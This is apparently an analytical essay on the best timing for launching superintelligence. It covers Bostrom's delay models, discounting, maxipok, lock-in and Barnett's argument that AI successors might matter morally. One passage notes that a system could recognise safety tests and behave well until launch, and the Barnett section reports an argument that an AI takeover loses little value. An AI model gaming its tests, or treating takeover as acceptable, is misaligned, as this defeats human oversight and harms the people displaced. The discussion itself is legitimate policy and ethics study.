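An immediate launch is best for people alive today in five of the nine cases, while some delay is always justified for the sake of the long future. The calculated waits for people alive today are probably too short, because a constant death rate of 2.5% overstates how many people die in the near term.

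The two viewpoints disagree most in the bottom left corner, where launching is very dangerous and safety improves slowly. Waiting a year lowers the risk by one percentage point. For people alive today, that isn't enough to justify the wait, because 2.5% of them would die during the year, and half of those would otherwise have survived a launch and lived for centuries. For the long future, one percentage point is ten times the yearly hazard, so humanity should keep waiting for more than a century.

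Bostrom notes that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch, because fast progress soon finishes the work and slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting. On his assumptions, if launching today carries a 50% risk of failure, the best wait for people alive today is longest when that risk falls at a steady 7% or 8% a year, and even then it is less than ten years.

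Longer waits require a higher starting risk. In his table of best delays, a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting about 36 years, and one that falls by 0.1% a year justifies 58. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table's figure of 14.3 years is a misprint. The formula gives 31.4 years, and a reader who rebuilt the model got the same result.

For all future people, as for people alive today, the best delay is longest when launch risk falls at an intermediate rate, but that rate is much slower and the delay much longer. With a starting risk of 50% and a hazard of 0.1% a year, the best delay peaks at about 230 years, when launch risk falls by about 0.33% a year.

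Fast safety progress brings the best launch dates from the two viewpoints closer together. In Gan's scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the launch risk every 2.9 months, a fall of about 94% a year. If the risk started at 50% and fell at that rate, the best wait would be about 17 months for people alive today and about two and a half years for all future people. Nobody has shown that safety research can work so quickly, but if it could, the choice between the two viewpoints would matter much less than making sure that companies did the research.

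### When the usual order changes

If waiting does not make a launch safer, launching at once is best from both viewpoints in almost every case. Haggstrom points out in *Full speed ahead* that an immediate launch is sometimes optimal in Bostrom's models even at a risk of 95%. In the basic model, this happens only when there is no safety progress. If the risk fell by even 0.1% a year, people alive today would do better to wait about 17 years.

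Without safety progress, the long future can justify a bigger gamble than the interests of people alive today. Suppose that the launch risk is permanently 98%. An immediate launch would give an average person 28 expected years, compared with 40 if no launch ever happens, so people alive today should prefer never to launch. But if the background existential hazard never falls to zero, humanity will eventually die out unless it launches. Launching is then better for the long future because it gives humanity a 2% chance of lasting. This reversal occurs only if safety progress has almost completely stopped. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, it disappears once launch risk falls by more than about 0.003% a year.

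The order can also change if a successful launch does little for people alive today. Suppose it raises their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, but still makes humanity permanently safe. In the worked example, their threshold drops from 32% to 11%, and their best wait grows from 9 years to 30. If the background existential hazard is 1% a year, the best wait for the long future is still 22 years, so people alive today should now want the later date.

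In an extreme version, the launch cures nobody and only removes a background extinction hazard of 0.1% a year. A successful launch would then raise life expectancy from 40 years to less than 42. People alive today should want to wait 71 years, compared with 64 for the long future, because a launch would risk most of their ordinary lives for little gain. The usual conclusion that people alive today should want an earlier launch than the long future therefore depends on superintelligence being very good at keeping people alive.

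### If the background hazard fades

Binder's threshold assumes that the background existential hazard stays constant until launch. If the danger would pass even without superintelligence, the interests of future people can justify a much longer wait than the formula gives.

Comparing each year only with the next can miss a better launch date further ahead. Suppose that launch risk is 10% and falls by 5% a year, and that the background hazard is 1% a year. The launch risk is below the threshold of 16%, so by the formula, it is best to launch now, which gives humanity a 90% chance of a long future. Waiting one year lowers that chance to 89.6%. But if the hazard will disappear in five years, perhaps because an arms race is about to end, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving until then, and can then take as long as it likes to make superintelligence safe.

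If the hazard fades more gradually, the best policy for humanity's survival may be never to launch. A hazard that is 0.1% this year and falls by a tenth every year adds up to about 1% over all future years, so humanity has about a 99% chance of surviving without superintelligence. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, it is always greater than the remaining background risk, so a launch at any date would lower humanity's chance of survival. People alive today would still do best with a launch after about nine years, because without one they would continue to die of old age even after the background hazard had faded.

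The result is different in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where the hazard rises before it falls and humanity's chance of surviving is about 65%. If a successful launch removed all the hazards they simulate, launching immediately with a risk below 35% would be better for the long future than never launching. Waiting for a safer launch might be better still, but humanity would be waiting through the most dangerous decades.

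These comparisons count a future without superintelligence as a success if humanity survives. Someone who believes that humanity needs superintelligence to achieve most of its potential would disagree, because on that view permanently giving it up would also be an existential catastrophe.

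## Checking the answer for people alive today

In the worked example, where launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people alive today do best with a launch after about nine years. This assumes that everybody has the same chance of dying each year, every year of life is worth the same, and safety research advances at a steady pace. More realistic assumptions can move the date by decades.

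### People of different ages

A constant death rate of 2.5% does not account for age. An 85-year-old has roughly a 10% chance of dying within a year. Waiting a year would lower launch risk by only 2.5 percentage points, while the risk of dying during that year would reduce her chance of living to see a successful launch by about 5 points, so she should want to launch now. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is so unlikely to die soon that he should want to wait about 35 years, until his death rate has risen to around 0.5%.

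Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way, but his tables describe the world population as a whole, and most keep the 2.5% rate throughout. The actual rate is about 0.75% and will rise as today's population ages. If it reaches 1.2% in twenty years, the best launch date in the worked example is about twenty years away, not nine. His tables are therefore a better guide to which way an assumption moves the date than to the date itself.

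### Years in the distant future

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year now.

Discounting shrinks the value of a very long life much more than that of an ordinary one. At a 3% discount rate, an average of 40 more years is worth as much as 18 undiscounted years, because 1/(0.025 + 0.03) is about 18. By the same calculation, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33, which is 1.8 times the value of an ordinary life instead of 35 times. If the only choice were to launch now or never, discounting would lower the highest acceptable launch risk from 97% to 44%.

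Life after a successful launch might also be better, which favours an earlier date. But this effect has a limit, because people who die in a failed launch miss the better life too. If launch risk falls by 10% a year and people discount the future at 3%, waiting would be worthwhile at any risk above 34%, even if life after the launch were infinitely good. In that case, if the risk started at 50%, the best wait would be about three and a half years.

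A large improvement in the quality of life can also make discounting shorten the wait rather than lengthen it, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. If life becomes twice as good and a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom calculates a wait of 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years at 5%.

His third adjustment is for the diminishing value of extra years. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, though the average number of years is the same as if they refused. Bostrom represents this with the function

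*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where *x* is the discounted and quality-adjusted length of life, and γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. He takes 0.26 as a typical figure from health economics. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much.

The table shows some of his results. Each row adds one assumption to those in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year |
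|---|---|---|---|
| None (the basic model) | 8 months | No wait | 9.4 years |
| People discount future years by 3% | 2.6 years | 29 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

The middle column changes a great deal and the last column only a little. When safety progress is slow, each year of waiting gains or loses very little, so a small change in values can move the best date by decades. Bostrom concludes that discounting alone rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is quite high. But at his medium rate, a risk of 50% or more that falls by 1% a year justifies waits of 29 to 97 years.

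The figure of 0.26 is also a weak basis for judging lives of a thousand years. Economists estimated it from preferences about lives of ordinary length, and nobody has had to choose between living for 500 years and living for 1,400. If extra centuries add much less value than the function implies, people alive today have less to gain from superintelligence, and the best launch date is later.

### Wealth against extinction

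The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but started with consumption, meaning what people can afford to buy, instead of length of life. A planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. If *g* is the growth rate with AI and δ is the yearly risk, the planner should keep running it as long as

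*g*/δ > *u*(*c*)/(*c* *u*′(*c*)).

The right-hand side is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another purchase.

Suppose, in round numbers, that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, that the extinction risk is 1% a year, and that a year of life is currently worth six years of consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, again written γ, but here describing how quickly extra consumption loses value.

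| Curvature of utility | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer. With γ = 2, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, so even enormous wealth cannot justify a large risk.

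Lower mortality changes this result, because extra wealth soon loses its value to the rich, while a longer life gives them more years to enjoy what they have. Suppose that γ is 2, people discount the future by 1% a year, and AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% but carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. People with a 1% yearly chance of dying should accept a risk of up to about 5%. If AI also halves their chance of dying, they should accept up to 29%. In his survey of earlier work, Bostrom likewise notes that the best running time in Jones's model is highly sensitive to diminishing returns, and that lower mortality greatly increases the tolerable risk.

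The case for an early launch therefore depends mainly on medical advances that extend life. Someone who expects superintelligence to make people rich but not long-lived should accept only a small launch risk, unless they think extra wealth stays valuable almost no matter how rich people already are.

In a 2024 forum post, Houlden extended Jones's model by adding growth without AI and letting pauses or investment make AI safer. If the economy would grow anyway, there is less to gain from running the AI. Safety progress matters more, because it makes stopping temporary. In the example above, an AI with a 2% yearly risk is not worth running at all, since 10% divided by 2% is five, which is less than the six years of consumption that a year of life is already worth. But if a pause halves the risk, a planner with γ = 1 should then run the same AI for 40 years.

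In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if we give no weight to future generations.

Spending of this kind could matter more to people alive today than choosing the right launch date. In the worked example, they can expect 700 more years with an immediate launch and 774 with a launch at the best time. If more money doubled the pace of safety progress to 10% a year, they could expect about 910. The best wait would still be about nine years, but the launch would be much safer.

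### Priority for the worse off

So far, an extra year has counted equally whoever gets it. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, sick or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Old and sick people are also less able to wait for better odds.

He gives no figures for this effect, but a rough calculation shows it could be large. Giving double weight to people who would die during the wait has about the same effect as doubling the death rate. In the worked example, that would cut the best wait from nine years to about six months.

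The best launch date depends on how age affects who counts as worse off. If the people with the fewest years left count as worse off, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner. It should come later if the worse off are the people who have lived the fewest years so far, because the young then get priority.

Bostrom rejects the second answer with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at thirty. There is only one dose of a treatment, which would let whoever receives it live to fifty. The ten-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived for less time. If we compare their whole lives, their claims are equal, since both would die at thirty without the treatment.

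Comparing whole lives does not clearly favour the young, either. Bostrom suggests that in rich countries, people around eighty may have the shortest expected total lifespans, because centenarians have already lived longer and children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. Infant deaths complicate the pattern in poor countries, and he leaves the overall effect open.

### Whether seventy years are enough

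Some people think that a person who has lived for about seventy years has had a full life and gains little from living much longer. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. If this view is right, a very long life loses most of its benefit, but a young person could still lose decades to a failed launch. The old have little to lose, so giving priority to the worse off now favours the young. These are reasons to launch later.

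Giving no weight to the years after seventy can greatly reduce the risk a person should accept. Suppose a thirty-year-old can expect to live 36 of the 40 years before she turns seventy, and a successful launch would raise this to 39. She should then prefer launching now to never launching only if the risk is below about 8%, compared with 97% in the basic model. If the launch also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 54%.

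Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness and the loss of friends. If people could be healthy at ninety, with their friends still alive, it is hard to see why their lives would stop being worth continuing. He also cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Patients still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time.

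This is good evidence against a sharp limit at seventy. It is weaker evidence about the value of a ninth century of life, since people can want another year very much without caring whether they live for 900 years or 1,400. A milder version of the full cup view, on which extra centuries add less and less, is more plausible than a fixed limit and still favours a later launch than the basic model does.

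### When safety progress comes in a burst

Safety research should speed up once researchers can study a launch-ready system directly, but Bostrom expects it to slow again as they use up the easiest improvements.

In his main scenario, he assumes that launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

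The best pause depends on the launch threshold in each phase. The threshold is low while research is fast, because a little more waiting still reduces the risk a lot. It rises when research slows down, so a risk that was worth waiting to reduce may no longer justify the delay. The table gives the thresholds from the basic formulas, assuming a background existential hazard of 0.1% a year for the long future.

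| Time since the system became ready | Yearly fall in launch risk | Threshold for people alive today | Threshold for the long future | Risk at the end, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 2% | 0.1% | 35% |
| Next year | 25% | 8% | 0.3% | 26% |
| Next five years | 5% | 32% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Afterwards | 2% | 54% | 4.7% | Keeps falling slowly |

If the risk is 50% when the system is ready, people alive today should want to pause for 1.3 years and then launch at a risk of 26%. By then the threshold has just risen from 8% to 32%, so further waiting is not worthwhile. Bostrom gets the same pause when he includes discounting and diminishing value. He finds that the best pause is 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5% and 6.3 years at 80% or more. The slow final phase begins at 6.3 years, and he never recommends waiting into it in this scenario, even at a starting risk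 of 99%.

From the impersonal view, the pause should continue until the risk reaches 4.7%, about 78 years after the system became ready. By then, most people alive today would have died. Waiting is justified at the start of the final phase because a 20% risk falling by 2% a year drops by 0.4 percentage points in the first year, while the background hazard adds less than 0.1 points.

This long wait is worthwhile only if the world stays fairly safe in the meantime. If the background hazard were above about 0.5% a year, launching at the end of the 5% phase would be best for the long future too. Such a hazard is quite possible once companies have systems powerful enough to launch as superintelligence, since thieves might steal one or a government might use one in a war. Greater danger during a pause also makes a shorter pause better for people alive today. When Bostrom doubles their death rate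 during the pause, their best pause at a starting risk of 20% falls from 1.3 years to about seven months.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom then lets the planner choose how quickly to develop the system as well as how long to pause. In one scenario, the system would normally arrive in ten years, and safety research would lower launch risk by 5% a year until then. If launch risk starts at 50%, he finds the best plan for people alive today is to develop the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Developing it at once avoids the deaths that would occur during a ten-year wait, and the pause allows time for the rapid safety progress that follows.

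He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy. Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he calls abhorrent. This criticism applies more to "swift to harbor" than to "slow to berth", since many opponents of a race to superintelligence would welcome a pause before launch.

The table compares four plans in this scenario. The two middle columns give the chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch. The first is based on Bostrom's constant death rate, and the second is based on about 8% of people dying in the first ten years, as current death rates suggest.

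| Plan | Launch risk | People alive today, 2.5% death rate | People alive today, current death rates | Humanity keeps its long future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now, then pause | 26% | 72% | 73% | 74% |
| Develop now, launch at once | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Develop in ten years, then pause | 16% | 64% | 77% | 83% |
| Develop in ten years, launch at once | 30% | 55% | 64% | 69% |

Hurrying to develop the system is better for people alive today if the death rate is 2.5%. At current death rates it is slightly worse, unless they discount the future or expect their lives to become much better. The advice to pause before launch is much more robust, because pausing helps in every column, whether the system arrives now or in ten years.

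The worst plan is to hurry and then skip the pause. So a company that speeds up because it expects to pause later takes a large risk if competition might prevent the pause. The table also assumes that ten years of research on weaker systems would fully apply to the final one. If little of that research carried over, there would be less reason to develop the system slowly.

### Launching when the tests look good

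A pause of fixed length wastes time if the system turns out to be safe, and may be too short if it turns out to be dangerous. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests to the model. The planner does not know the launch risk when the system is ready, but considers seven values between 1% and 99% equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing a test equals its launch risk at that time.

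The planner then needs a policy instead of a launch date, launching early after a series of passes and waiting longer after repeated failures. In the main scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, where the third phase brings progress of 10% a year, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Testing leaves the planner better off in both, but it raises expected utility by less than 4% in every scenario.

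The gains are small partly because the tests are few and crude. At the assumed pace, researchers run only two tests in the first 1.3 years. A system with a 20% launch risk and one with a 10% risk will both usually pass a test, so the results hardly distinguish them. Bostrom adds that researchers might also learn what to fix from real tests, a benefit his model leaves out.

The model also assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often. A system that recognises tests and behaves well until launch would break this assumption, and a series of passes would lead the planner to launch too early. Tests are most useful when developers have independent reason to think the system cannot recognise them.

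### Longer lives without superintelligence

Several readers of the forum version objected that superintelligence is not the only way to live longer. Ordinary medical research might slow ageing, and people might use cryonics, preserving their brains at very low temperatures in the hope that later technology could revive them.

Either would reduce the harm from waiting. In the worked example, halving the death rate for people alive today lengthens their best wait from 9 years to 19. Cutting it by 90% lengthens the wait to 53 years, close to the 64-year wait that is best for the long future when the hazard is 0.1%. Successful life extension would therefore remove most of the disagreement between the two views.

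Bostrom includes a version of this in his model of pauses. If the launch risk is 50% when the system is ready, and the death rate then falls immediately to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. It isn't longer mainly because people in his model still discount the future by 3% a year, which makes them impatient even when they are in little danger of dying. At a discount rate of 1.5%, the best pause is 14.9 years.

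The critics mainly object that he never estimates how likely a breakthrough in life extension is without superintelligence. He works through several scenarios for safety progress, but he leaves this possibility out of his main tables. This makes an early launch look better than it should, since even an uncertain hope of a breakthrough is a reason to wait.

A small change to the basic model shows how much this matters. Let *b* be the yearly chance of a breakthrough that gives everybody the same life expectancy as a successful launch. The threshold for people alive today becomes

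*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r* + *b*).

The yearly chance of a breakthrough, *b*, enters the formula in the same way as the rate of safety progress, because both offer a way to reach a long life without taking today's launch risk. If *b* is 2%, or about a one-in-three chance within twenty years, the best wait in the worked example grows from 9 years to 13. If launch risk falls by only 2% a year instead of 5%, the same chance of a breakthrough changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting more than 14 years.

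The critics are therefore right that the omission matters, especially when safety progress is slow. But someone who thinks a breakthrough is very unlikely without superintelligence can reasonably keep Bostrom's dates. In reply to readers, Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a later launch. He thought there was a decent chance that current cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. He also noted that ageing research has progressed slowly so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

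### Certain deaths and shared risk

A reader compared a 97% launch risk to the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom pointed out that his later models include more factors, and the reader answered that those models have the same problem. In the worked example, the best date for people alive today carries a launch risk of 32%. A launch that was certain to kill about two and a half billion people and gave the rest very long lives would score just as well.

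Bostrom's adjustments for discounting, quality and diminishing value don't make either launch better than the other. They change how much a person values each possible life, but each person faces the same possible lives with the same probabilities under both launches. Giving extra weight to the worst-off lives doesn't favor either launch, because the expected number of deaths is the same.

To rank one launch above the other, we need to care about something beyond each person's prospects. If we care about humanity's survival, we should prefer the launch that is certain to kill 97% of people, since the roughly 240 million survivors could rebuild. But if we dislike unequal outcomes, we should prefer the shared risk, because everyone then lives or dies together.

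The objection therefore shows that a policy can be in everyone's interest beforehand even though many people would refuse to carry it out, but it does not show that the calculation of each person's interest is wrong.

### Whether the launch would ever come

In the basic model, a planner who recalculates the date every year still launches eventually, because the threshold stays constant. If the threshold falls along with the launch risk, the planner can postpone forever. Suppose, in the worked example, that medicine lowers the death rate by 5% every year, just as research lowers the launch risk by 5%. Waiting another year then always gains slightly more than it loses, so the planner never launches. This would not be a mistake, since people would be getting longer lives without taking the launch risk.

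A changing group of decision-makers is more worrying. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are always neither very old nor very sick, each new group may have its own reasons for delay. In the worked example, a group that considers only its own interests and always has a yearly death rate of 0.2% (roughly that of a forty-year-old in a rich country) would launch after 59 years, when the risk had fallen to 2.4%. A committee whose members were always healthy twenty-year-olds would never launch, because success would not lower their death rate.

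People may also keep postponing the launch because they give too much weight to the immediate future. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but hesitates at the edge. An ordinary discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain the hesitation. Similarly, a government might sincerely plan to launch next year, then make the same plan again a year later. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but thinks it could happen if a single dominant actor or an international body controlled the date.

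## Checking whether minimising existential risk is the right goal

In the worked example, the best launch date for the long future was 64 years away. That date maximises the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, with every successful launch counted as 1 and every failed launch as 0. This is a shortcut, because people who hold the total view want the future to contain as much wellbeing as possible. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder acknowledges that the model also leaves out catastrophes that cause enormous suffering.

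If some successes are much better than others, building superintelligence on a date that slightly lowers humanity's chance of survival could still be better for future people, because it could make the better successes more likely. There is also less reason to wait if some failures would leave behind a valuable civilisation.

### Maxipok and its assumption

The shortcut follows maxipok, the rule of thumb Bostrom proposed in a 2013 paper. He argued that whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humanity, we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

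The rule is appealing partly because people can follow it without knowing what the ideal future looks like, just as a doctor can resuscitate a newborn without knowing what the child will do with her life. But the rule doesn't account for how good the future will be if humanity survives, and some ways of surviving may be much worse than others.

The research organisation Forethought illustrates the problem with a hypothetical choice about world government, in which small terrorist groups can kill everyone with bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable. Someone following maxipok would support the government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what it could be.

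The general formula for how much an action *x* improves the future is

ΔEV = (*P*ₓ − *P*ᵦ)*K*ᵦ + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*ᵦ).

*P* is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, *K* is the average value of the futures that avoid one, and the subscript ᵦ marks the baseline of doing nothing useful. The first term is the value an action adds by making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value it adds by improving the futures that avoid one. For the world government, the first term is +0.01 and the second is −0.05.

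Maxipok would still be a safe guide if the second term were always tiny. It would be tiny under an assumption Forethought calls Dichotomy: whatever we do, the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value. Bostrom accepted in 2013 that his concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in value. He thought they might not, because extinction is all or nothing and many fairly good civilisations might improve until they were close to the best possible one.

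### Would survivors end up in the same place?

Perhaps civilisations either go extinct or flourish, because any society wise enough to survive would gradually work out what is valuable and pursue it.

The obvious counterexample is an immortal dictator. He might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments in case they changed his mind. Less extreme societies could also fail to learn what is good or act on it, for instance because earlier decisions constrain them.

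An economic reply to this is that people who became unimaginably rich would spend nearly everything on doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly. Selfish spending adds less and less to someone's life, as a tenth house adds less than the first, while moral spending may keep its value because the millionth life saved matters as much as the first. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to own as many stars as possible. People may also compete to be the richest, which can absorb any amount of wealth. And those who do spend on moral aims may have the wrong ones, as in Forethought's example of people building endless temples to their favourite god.

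Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. If a hundred billion happy people lived in freedom, on a restored Earth or beyond it, with almost no suffering, few of us would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something even better. If such a world is already close to the best possible, then so are most decent futures, and survival is nearly all that matters.

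The ceiling would have to be at a convenient height, though. If it's too high, surviving futures will differ greatly in value, and if it's too low, the world may already be near it and have little to gain from a long future. A ceiling on total value also means that human happiness can add less value if the universe already contains many happy aliens, which seems an odd reason to care less about extinction.

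The last defence relies on the assumption that the best use of matter and energy is more than a thousand times better than nearly any other likely use, so a civilisation would either aim at that use or achieve almost nothing by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and in one survey over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But the brain's response to light and sound grows much more slowly than the stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. Forethought remains agnostic, which seems right because human reports are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built yet.

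Even if the best use of space is a thousand times better than other uses, different groups may divide space between them. If a group that pursues the best use gets 30% of the stars and the others waste theirs, the future has roughly 30% of its possible value. Raising that share to 31% would be an enormous benefit but would not prevent an existential catastrophe.

### What defenders of maxipok can say

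The argument against Dichotomy is convincing, but it is weaker as an argument against maxipok. Forethought tests maxipok as a precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is nearly the best overall is also very close to the best at reducing existential risk. But Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can lead to bad decisions about a world government and still guide people better than the alternatives. A replacement would have to work better in practice. "Make the future go well" is hard to act on, while governments that disagree about what a good society looks like can still agree not to end the world.

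Defenders of maxipok can also rely on a weaker assumption, that most permanent mistakes would leave humanity with less than a tenth of the value it could have achieved. Such mistakes would be existential catastrophes by definition, so maxipok already covers them. The standard example is a permanent global dictatorship.

This reply keeps the rule defensible but makes launch risk much harder to estimate. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) argues that even if we survive, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been. If he is right and that shortfall is permanent, most launches that people would call successful would also be existential catastrophes. Estimates of 5% or 20% would then be far too low, because forecasters had extinction and loss of control in mind, not a peaceful but mediocre civilisation.

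The division of space could also support maxipok. If thousands of groups each settle their own region, their successes and failures will largely average out, and nobody today can do much to change the average. Surviving until the division would again matter most. But if there are only two or three groups, a small change in who gets what could matter a great deal. A superintelligence launched by one of a handful of companies or countries looks more like the case with few groups.

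Some people also defend maxipok by arguing that nothing short of an existential catastrophe has lasting effects. Empires and ideologies fade, so trying to improve them has no lasting benefit. But if only extinction has lasting effects, the goal should be the survival of any civilisation descended from ours. An AI that killed everyone and then settled the galaxy would achieve that goal, so this defence would remove much of the reason to worry about misaligned AI.

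### A date that changes who is in charge

Superintelligence may stop ideologies from fading. Forethought thinks a permanent lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction, and describes two ways it could happen.

A government could have advanced AI systems enforce a constitution forever. Human officials die, and their successors reinterpret the rules, but AI systems can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare themselves with the original to check that their goals haven't drifted.

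The other way is through space settlement. An attacker would have to cross light years to reach a defended star, and the defenders could hide behind dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If these advantages make defence much easier than attack, whoever settles a star first may keep it permanently.

So it matters who holds power at the launch and shortly afterwards. Suppose launch risk is 10% whether the launch happens in 2030 or 2035. In 2030 a single ruler would control the system, and the future would reach 40% of its potential on average. By 2035 several democracies would control it jointly, and the average would be 80%. Someone who only minimises existential risk would slightly prefer 2030 because it avoids five years of background hazard, even though waiting would nearly double the expected value of the future.

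The threshold formula can include this effect. If waiting makes the average successful future better by a proportion *g* each year, *h* − *g* replaces the background existential hazard *h*. In the worked example, *h* is 0.1% a year. If successful futures got worse by 0.9% a year, perhaps because power was becoming more concentrated, the best wait would shrink from 64 years to 22, the same as if the hazard were 1%. If they improved by 0.05% a year, the best wait would grow to 77 years. If they improved by 0.1% a year or more, it would be best to wait as long as the improvement lasted.

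These changes are very small. Nobody can measure whether next year's likely controllers of superintelligence would produce a future 0.1% better or worse than this year's, but a trend of that size affects the date for building it as much as all the risk of pandemics and nuclear war in the background hazard.

The trend could run either way. Waiting gives people more time to debate the rights of digital minds, agree how to divide space, and spread control of AI among more countries. But Bostrom warns that a pause that exempts national security could move AI development into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of coups. Enforcing a pause might also require a powerful control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

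When waiting only slightly improves humanity's chance of a long future, a small loss in that future's value can cancel the benefit. In the earlier comparison between launching now at a 5% risk and launching in ten years at 1.7%, waiting raises the chance from 95% to 97%. If enforcing the wait permanently made the future 2.5% less valuable, launching now would be better. In the 50% example, waiting 64 years instead of 9 raises the chance from 68% to 92%, so enforcement would have to destroy more than a quarter of the future's value to cancel the gain.

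People could also delay the lock-in without delaying the launch. Forethought suggests treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. A superintelligence could then start curing diseases while people were still deciding who owns those resources. But whoever controls the first superintelligence would have to accept limits on their power just when those limits were easiest to ignore.

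### Barnett's argument about AI successors

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the usual impersonal case for delay overlooks possible differences in value among successful launches and among failed ones.

That case combines Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed with the claim that slowing AI down makes it safer. Barnett objects that the 2003 argument applies much better to an asteroid than to a misaligned AI. An asteroid that kills everyone leaves an empty planet, whereas AI systems that kill or disempower everyone might go on to build a civilisation across the galaxy, with vast numbers of minds living good lives.

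On the total view, a good life counts equally whether it belongs to a human or a machine. Unless we have reason to expect AI lives to be worse or fewer, an AI takeover loses little of the long future's value. Barnett concludes that the usual case rests on a preference for the human species rather than on utilitarian reasoning. He compares the takeover to one human generation replacing another, where everyone also dies and others carry on.

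He accepts that the takeover would be a disaster for the people it killed. But that is a person-affecting reason, and anyone relying on it also has to count the people who would die during a delay. He also accepts that someone could build a consistent utilitarian case for delay by showing that AI lives would have little value, but he complains that people who argue for delay rarely do this.

Bostrom's own definition of existential risk allows for this argument, because it refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include a misaligned superintelligence. Under that definition, a takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the civilisation that follows achieves little of what was possible. Strictly speaking, a total utilitarian should count only those takeovers in launch risk.

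### Would AI successors have good lives?

The simplest reply is that the machines might feel nothing, in which case a galaxy full of factories and libraries would contain no wellbeing. Barnett answers that many people who worry about AI risk are functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of. They have little reason to assume that advanced AI systems would be unconscious.

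He also suggests that wellbeing may consist in satisfied preferences, and that economic pressure will make AI systems act like agents with complex aims. But it is unclear which aims count towards wellbeing. A thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature and a plant grows towards the light, but hardly anyone thinks they are better off when they succeed. AI systems are far more sophisticated, but sophistication may not be what makes a preference matter.

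Someone could instead reply that AI systems might be conscious but probably wouldn't fill the universe with anything valuable. Children share many of their parents' values because they resemble them in genes, upbringing and culture, whereas a misaligned AI has, by definition, failed to acquire the values its makers intended. Barnett points out that developers train these systems on human writing, so their minds won't be random. He also thinks AI systems could care either less or more than humans do about the wellbeing of others. People have let enormous suffering continue on farms and in wars, so human control doesn't guarantee a good future.

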